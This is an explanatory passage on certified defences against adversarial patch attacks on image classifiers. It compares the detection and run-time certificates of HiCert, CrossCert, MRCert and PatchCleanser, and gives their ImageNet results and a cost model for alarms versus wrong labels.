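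This is a fair defence for a checkpoint where officers inspect whatever the machine rejects, but a much weaker one for a system that has to act on most of its inputs, since HiCert passes 57% of clean photographs to the fallback at τ = 0.8. Any rule that rejects doubtful inputs, with or without a certificate, would also produce part of the improvement in accepted labels. Zhou and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. They report that false alerts change little up to τ = 0.4 and climb steeply above 0.8, and they suggest photographing an object several times to reduce false alerts.

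### A test with real attacks

Zhou and colleagues also ran an attack program against the detectors, the first such test of certified patch detection that they know of. For each of 500 images per dataset, the program started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 steps using the network's gradients. After every step, they checked whether the altered image had a wrong label and whether each detector warned. A detector failed on an image if it missed even one wrong label.

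On ImageNet, the attack beat the one-mask detector on more than a quarter of the photographs at each patch size from 32 to 96 pixels. In the highlighted example, the one-mask detector withstood the attack on 67.2% of the photographs, and HiCert at a threshold of 0.8 withstood it on 94%. PatchGuard++ at the same threshold ranged from 6.4% to 49.4%. HiCert stayed above 80% on all three datasets.

With a 32-pixel patch, the attack succeeded on almost every ImageNet photograph that lacked one-mask agreement. So for this detector and dataset, the missing certificates mostly reflect real weaknesses rather than a coarse proof. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded on somewhat more than a quarter of the uncertified images.

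The attack program in this test used no information about the detectors and was designed only to fool the network. An attacker who also aimed to keep every masked copy in agreement, with high confidence, might do better against HiCert. The test also counted rejections as successes, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### An attacker who wants the alarm

That scoring makes sense if the attacker wants a wrong label, but another attacker may be content to stop the system from working. A detection certificate doesn't protect against this second attacker, because it allows the detector to reject every altered version of an image. If a car hands control to the driver whenever its detector rejects an image, one sticker on a road sign could make every car of that model do so at the same spot.

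Setting off an alarm is also easier than getting a wrong label past the detector, which requires the attacker to make the network give the same wrong label to the input and all 36 masked copies. He can cause a rejection by changing only one of those 37 labels. If the image has one-mask agreement, any patch that fools the network sets off the alarm. HiCert makes alarms even easier to trigger, because the attacker can lower the confidence of one masked copy below τ without changing any label.

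No attacker is needed either. Dirt or a lens flare in the wrong place can change one label in 37.

Such a system needs a guarantee that every altered version gets the correct label and no warning. Under the rules in the table above, this would mean that no patch can change the network's label for the image itself or for any copy in which the patch is still visible. That amounts to a proof that the network withstands patches without masks, and researchers introduced masks because nobody had such a proof for networks of this size.

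Adding PatchCleanser's second round of masks to a one-mask detector does not help. Zhou and colleagues observe in the CrossCert paper that this round starts exactly when the detector warns, so every label it recovered would come with a warning.

### CrossCert's unwavering certificate

Zhou and colleagues call a clean image *certifiably unwavering* if the defence gives it and all its altered versions the same label without raising an alarm. Their example is a self-service passport counter, which should match a traveller to a certified photo without an alarm even if the face is partly injured or covered.

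CrossCert runs two certified classifiers on every input. One is PatchCleanser, and the other takes a vote over narrow strips of the image. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the two labels differ. If both classifiers have a classification certificate for a clean image and agree on its label, both return that label for every altered version, so there is never a warning.

CrossCert also warns when PatchCleanser falls back on the most common label because no masked copy has passed the second round of masking. In the original procedure, this fallback can return the right label for an attacked image that is certified, so the warning would sometimes be unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the second masks to every copy, not only to those that disagree with the majority. If the clean image has two-mask agreement, the copy that hides the patch then always passes, so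 this warning is never raised for an image that PatchCleanser certifies.

For the remaining images, CrossCert tries to prove detection. The proof can hold even if each of the two classifiers is open to attack, as long as no patch can push both to the same wrong label. For each classifier, CrossCert therefore lists every combination of patch position and wrong label for which an attack might succeed.

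- PatchCleanser can return a wrong label k without a warning only if some pair of masks that together cover the patch gives the label k on the clean image.
- The strip vote can return k only if the strips that vote for k, together with all the strips the patch touches, are at least as many as the untouched strips that vote for the correct label.

If the two lists have no combination in common, every change of label sets off a warning.

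In the earlier example of the sign, 140 strips vote for "stop", 70 for "speed limit" and 14 for other labels, and a patch touches 50 strips. An attacker may be able to turn the vote to "speed limit" but not to "yield", because "yield" would get at most 64 votes and "stop" would keep at least 90. If some of PatchCleanser's masked copies of the sign read "yield" and the rest read "stop", neither classifier can certify the sign alone. But an attack that makes PatchCleanser output "yield" cannot make the strips vote for it too, so CrossCert certifies detection.

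On ImageNet with a 2% patch and a ViT-B network, CrossCert labelled 81.8% of clean photographs correctly and certified 39.5% as unwavering. It certified the correct label for 57.8%, with or without a warning, and certified detection for 63.2%. The unwavering share was 44.7% for a 1% patch and 35.5% for a 3% patch. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch it was 67.7%, and on CIFAR-100 it was 39.1%. Certification took 41 hours for ImageNet, mostly for PatchCleanser.

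The gap between 57.8% and 39.5% arises because the strip vote must also certify the image. Zhou and colleagues note that if both classifiers were the same, CrossCert would reduce to that classifier and never warn. By their definition, PatchCleanser alone would then be unwavering on all 57.8%. Adding the strip vote raises certified detection by 5.3 points and lowers the unwavering share by 18.3 points. The trade looks poor on these numbers, although the extra warnings may catch attacks on images that have no certificate.

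Zhou and colleagues do not report how often CrossCert rejects clean images. The share could be considerable, because CrossCert warns whenever its two classifiers disagree, and classifiers that vote over strips make many more mistakes on clean images than double-masking does.

### When is a detector worth its alarms?

The choice between a detector and a certified classifier depends on what wrong labels and alarms cost. Suppose a wrong label that the system acts on costs 1 and a correct one costs 0. An alarm costs a, the sum of the costs of the interruption and the fallback's work, plus the probability that the fallback gets the answer wrong. If the fallback is a person who mislabels one image in ten, a is at least 0.1, however little work the check takes.

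The one-mask detector's rates come from the HiCert experiments above. The classifier's rates, 82.5% clean accuracy and 61.1% certified accuracy, are those *PatchCURE* reports for PatchCleanser on the same type of network. For attacked inputs, the model uses the worst case, in which the attacker gets a wrong label on every uncertified image and sets off an alarm on every image with a detection certificate.

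| Defence | Average cost of a clean input | Average cost of an attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 0.175 | 0.389 |
| One-mask detector | 0.066 + 0.241a | 0.307 + 0.693a |
| Rejecting everything | a | a |

On clean inputs, the detector does better than PatchCleanser if an alarm is less than 0.45 times as bad as a wrong label (a < 0.45). This is because the detector rejects 10.9% of photographs that the network would have mislabelled, and avoiding those errors outweighs the harm from its alarms.

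On attacked inputs, the limit on *a* falls to 0.12. The detector does better when *a* is less than 1 − *c*/*d*, where *d* is the share of images with certified detection and *c* is the share with certified classification. For a 2% patch, the other reported pairs of rates give limits of 0.08 for CrossCert and 0.18 for the one-mask detector in *PatchCURE*, whose smaller masks certify detection on 74.3% of images. The limit reaches 0.32 for the *PatchCURE* network with the widest regions.

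When every input is attacked, the detector is never the best choice. Its cost is then an average of 1 and a, while rejecting everything costs a, which is less whenever an alarm costs less than a wrong label. The detector's advantage over rejecting everything is that it accepts clean inputs, and the range of alarm costs at which it is the best of the three options shrinks as attacks become more common.

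| Share of inputs attacked | Detector beats PatchCleanser if a is below | Detector beats rejecting everything if a is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.35 |

If attackers target 10% of inputs, for example, the detector has the lowest loss of the three when an alarm is between 13% and 37% as bad as a wrong label. Once they target about 35% of inputs, the detector no longer has the lowest loss, however bad an alarm is relative to a wrong label.

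Suppose a passport gate loses 1,000 dollars with every wrong label. An alarm costs 50 dollars in delay and 50 in an officer's time, and the officer is wrong once in 20 cases, which adds another 50. The total is 150 dollars, so a is 0.15. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the average cost per input is 177 dollars for PatchCleanser, 150 for sending everyone to the officer, 105 for the one-mask detector and 97 for HiCert at τ = 0.8. If each alarm instead costs 500 dollars because it closes the gate for a while, the averages are 177 dollars for PatchCleanser, 191 for the one-mask detector and 296 for HiCert.

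HiCert's extra alarms can be worthwhile, but only when a, the cost of an alarm, is low. On clean inputs, HiCert at 0.8 beats the one-mask detector if a is below 0.17, and HiCert at 0.5 beats it if a is below 0.27. On attacked inputs, HiCert is better for any a below 1 because it turns wrong labels into alarms.

The model is based on ImageNet photographs, where the undefended network misclassifies 17.5% of clean images. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes for a detector to catch, so false alarms are harder to justify. The model also assumes that PatchCleanser mislabels every uncertified image. The HiCert attack test supports that assumption for the one-mask detector but did not include PatchCleanser. If attacks on PatchCleanser succeed less often than that, it becomes the better choice at a lower level of harm per alarm than the table gives.

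The loss depends on the attacker's goal as well as the rates. If the attacker only wants to cause wrong labels and doesn't attack certified images, the loss per attacked input is 0.307 with the detector and 0.389 with PatchCleanser, regardless of the loss assigned to an alarm.

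## What can be proved about an input that has already arrived?

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images whose labels they know. A deployed system receives images without labels, and its user can't tell whether someone has already added a patch to the image.

- "This test image is certified" means that no patch on this clean image can get a wrong label past the defence. Developers can prove it in advance, because they have the clean image and its label.
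- "This incoming image raised no warning" is something the user observes.
- "This incoming image has the label that its clean original would have had" is what the user wants to know. A proof of it is a *run-time certificate*.

The one-mask detector has a certified accuracy of 69.3% on ImageNet, which means that for about 69 in 100 clean photographs, no attack covered by the certificate can cause a wrong label without being detected. A user can't tell from this figure whether the photograph they received was originally one of these.

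### What the absence of a warning proves

When the one-mask detector raises no warning, the classifier gives every masked copy the same label as the image, including the copy whose mask hides the patch, if there is one. An unflagged label is therefore always the label of some masked copy of the clean original, but the lack of a warning proves nothing more. The label is guaranteed to be right only if the clean original had one-mask agreement on the true label, which the user can't check without the original.

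In the earlier example of the dog photograph with one "cat" copy, a successful attack makes the model label the altered image and all 36 copies "cat". An untouched photograph of a cat produces the same 37 labels. Zhou and colleagues point out in the HiCert paper that a rule that looks only for disagreement between labels can't warn on the first image without also warning on the second, which would mean warning on every input.

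If a system acts on every unflagged label, the reliability of those labels depends on how many inputs are attacks. The one-mask detector accepts 75.9% of clean ImageNet photographs, including 6.6% with a wrong label. As in the cost comparison above, the table assumes that an attacker gets a wrong label accepted on every uncertified photograph and sets off an alarm on every certified one.

| Share of inputs attacked | Share of unflagged labels that are wrong |
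|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 35.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

The certificates hold in every row. In the last row, the detector flags every wrong label on a certified photograph, but every label given without a warning is wrong, because all of those labels are for uncertified photographs.

### Checking every image one patch away

Yatsura and colleagues, who proposed Demasked Smoothing, describe how to obtain a run-time certificate. If an incoming image x′ differs from its clean original x only inside one square, then x is in A(x′), the set of images that can be made by putting a patch on x′. The defender doesn't know which image in A(x′) is x, but if the defence gives them all the same label, it gives x that label.

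The ordinary proof of certified classification can be applied to the incoming image, with the defence's own label in place of the true one. In one defence, five masked and repaired copies of the image vote on each pixel's label, and a patch can change at most two of the votes. If all five agree on a pixel of the incoming image, at least three of the five votes would be the same for the clean original, so the majority vote gives that pixel the same label in both images.

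Yatsura and colleagues note that their detection method can't provide such a certificate. Its proof needs the agreement check to succeed on both the clean and the altered image, and the user has only one of them.

The argument works when the perturbation set also contains the reverse of every attack. This is true of patch attacks and attacks bounded by a distance, but not of some attacks on text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the example of an attacker who inserts words. Getting back to the original text then means deleting a few words from the received one, so the certificate has to cover deletions.

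For attacks limited by distance, a run-time certificate requires the defender to check a radius as large as the attack, as Wong and Kolter's rule does. Tramèr's detector checks only half that radius, so the label of an accepted input is guaranteed to be correct only if the detector would also have accepted the clean original with the correct label. The detector's factor-of-two advantage therefore disappears for a user who requires a run-time certificate. The smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues show this effect for attacks of size up to 1.0.

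| What the defence guarantees | Radius the clean image needs | Share of ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the clean image and never accepts a wrong label for an altered version | 0.5 | 49% |
| It also gives the clean image a run-time certificate | 1.0 | 37% |
| It also gives every altered version a run-time certificate | 2.0 | 19% |

The last row follows because moving an image by 1.0 reduces its smoothing radius by at most 1.0. All three rows ignore sampling error. These certificates take a lot of computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothing used 2,000 passes through the network for each ImageNet photograph and certified a correct label on 56.1% of them at a radius of 0.14. The faster substitute used 51 passes and reached 48.5%, but it falsely approved 2.3% of all inputs, an error that a run-time certificate is supposed to rule out for the input at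 hand.

### What an attacked image needs

Yatsura and colleagues observe that certified accuracy on a clean test set estimates how often a new clean image will get a run-time certificate. To estimate how often an attacked image will get one, they test each clean image against two patches, because any image one patch away from an attacked image is at most two patches away from the clean one. On a dataset of everyday scenes, their method certified the correct label for 42% of pixels against two patches, each covering 0.1% of the image.

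The bus displays show why the second patch matters. With the routes 111 and 777, PatchCleanser correctly classifies the display 117 as 111. But 177 is also one digit away from 117, and its correct label is 777. The defence can't give one label to every display within one digit of 117, so it can't issue a certificate. If the routes are 11111 and 77777 and the display shows 11117, any further one-digit change leaves at least three ones, so a certificate is possible.

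### Why two masks cannot certify a changed label

In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues show that the usual two-mask defences have a more basic problem. Their run-time version of two-mask agreement certifies an incoming image x′ if f(x′ ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = f(x′) for every pair of masks. They prove that if the clean image x is certified and the patch has changed the network's label (f(x′) ≠ f(x)), then x′ can't be certified.

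1. Some mask m hides the patch, so x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m.
2. The clean image has a certificate, and the pairs include m applied twice, so f(x ⊙ m) = f(x).
3. Therefore f(x′ ⊙ m) = f(x), which differs from f(x′).
4. A certificate for x′ would require f(x′ ⊙ m) = f(x′), so there is none.

PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for x′, but its certificate is missing on exactly the images where the patch affected the model's predictions. Adding masks in the same way doesn't help, because every version of the test compares the masked copies with the label the attacker changed.

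The result depends partly on that comparison with the unmasked image's label. PatchCleanser's proof never uses this label, so a looser certificate could require only that the copies with two masks agree with one another. An attacked image could then receive a certificate if the attack fails under every pair of masks, but not if it succeeds under even one pair, because that copy would disagree with the copy that hides the patch.

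### How MRCert certifies an attacked image

MRCert first chooses a label.

1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the unmasked image, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that copy's label.
3. If there is none, it looks for a pair of masks whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that label.
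4. If this also fails, it returns the label of the unmasked image.

An image whose label comes from step 1 gets a certificate if every copy with three masks also has that label. An image whose label comes from step 2 gets one if, for some mask M, the copy masked with M keeps its label under any *three* further masks. M is a guess at where the patch is, and the rest of the image has to pass the test with that region covered. The test no longer includes a comparison with the attacker's label.

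To prove that the second certificate is sound, let ℓ be the label of the copy under M. Let z be any image that differs from the incoming one by one patch, such as the clean original, and let N be a mask that hides the difference. With M and N applied, z and the incoming image are identical, so z gets the label ℓ under M, N and any two further masks. We then run the labelling procedure on z.

- Step 1 checks the copy under M and N, which has the label ℓ, so it can only return ℓ.
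- Steps 2 and 3 test each candidate under any two further masks, including M and N. That copy also has the label ℓ, so these steps can only return ℓ.
- Step 4 never runs, because M and N together pass step 3. (If M and N are the same mask, it passes step 2.)

The procedure therefore gives ℓ to the incoming image and to its clean original.

If a clean image has four-mask agreement, every version of it with one patch gets a certificate. The mask that hides the patch serves as M, and adding any three more masks gives the same result as applying all four to the clean image, which the classifier labels correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such a clean image *round-trip certified*. CrossCert's unwavering certificate, by contrast, gives the user no proof about the image that has arrived.

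### What MRCert achieves

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE*, run on the same network, and with a vote over narrow strips. They added the run-time check of Yatsura and colleagues to the vote. The table gives shares of clean ImageNet photographs. The last two columns count only photographs with the correct label.

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certificate for the clean image | Certificate for every patched version |
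|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchCURE* | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Strip vote | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| *PatchCURE* | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| Strip vote | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

MRCert keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy, while the strip vote loses about 10 points. But MRCert's certificates become much rarer as the patch grows, because its masks have to hide more of the photograph. Its network splits the photograph into 14 columns. A 32-pixel patch can touch three of them, so four masks can hide 12. With a 16-pixel patch, four masks hide at most eight columns if each mask is as small as possible.

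The strip vote can certify attacked images because it uses only the vote counts, not the label of the whole image. A certificate usually requires a lead of more than 2D votes, where D is the number of strips a patch can touch. An attack may already have reduced the incoming image's lead by 2D votes, so a clean lead above 4D guarantees a certificate for every patched version. With 224 strips of 19 pixels, 4D is 136 votes for a 16-pixel patch and 200 for a 32-pixel patch.

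On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, the strip vote round-trip certifies 28.6% of images and MRCert certifies 28.2%. On ImageNette, the strip vote certifies 57.3% and MRCert certifies 66.7%.

MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, or about 2.4 seconds each. That is no longer than the times reported for PatchCleanser and CrossCert, because MRCert, like *PatchCURE*, applies its masks partway through the network. However, neither MRCert nor its rivals work for patches much larger than these. *PatchCURE* and the strip vote certified no photographs against two 48-pixel patches, and a round-trip certificate against one such patch requires certification against two.

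Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with real 16-pixel patches. The undefended network labelled 14.6% correctly. On the photographs it got wrong, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate 35.1% of the time, and *PatchCURE* never did. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network got every photograph wrong, and MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of them. The attack targeted the network, not MRCert's labelling rule, so an attack on the rule might lower these figures, though not below what the round-trip certificates guarantee.

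### Labels the user can act on

In the test with 32-pixel patches, *PatchCURE* returned the correct label on 62.2% of the photographs and MRCert on 49.0%. But *PatchCURE* issued no certificates, so its user would see 500 labels and couldn't tell the 311 correct ones from the 189 wrong ones. MRCert's user would have certificates on 124 correct labels. Without a run-time certificate, a user of certified classification can't tell which answers are protected.

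PatchCleanser could partly remedy this by flagging every label that comes from its second round of masks. The user would know which labels to treat with caution and could still use PatchCleanser's best guess. But like the one-mask detector's warnings, the flag would appear on many clean photographs, and it would not appear when an attack made all the copies agree.

The run-time certificate can also be used to detect attacks. Suppose a defence accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every copy with two masks, and rejects it otherwise. Any accepted label is the one PatchCleanser would give the clean original, so if PatchCleanser labels the clean photograph correctly, no patch can get a wrong label accepted. The published figures for PatchCleanser on a ViT-B masked autoencoder imply certified detection on 82.5% of photographs if those whose clean version is rejected still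 count, and on 61.1% under the joint criterion.

On the same type of network, HiCert reaches 77.9% and 61.4% with a similar false alarm rate (26%). The two-mask rule is therefore at least as good, but it needs up to 666 passes per image instead of about 37. Like any detector, it also lets an attacker stop the system from answering, whereas MRCert still answers on photographs that have a round-trip certificate.

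A run-time certificate can be wrong about the true label if the defence already mislabelled the clean original. In the smoothing experiments at a radius of 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports certificates for 70.1% of photographs but certified correct labels for only 56.1%, so one certified label in five was wrong. At a radius of 0.5, about one in eight was wrong. Zhou and colleagues raise this as an objection to the strip vote, since a defence that mislabels more clean images can certify more wrong labels. They don't report how often MRCert certifies a wrong label.
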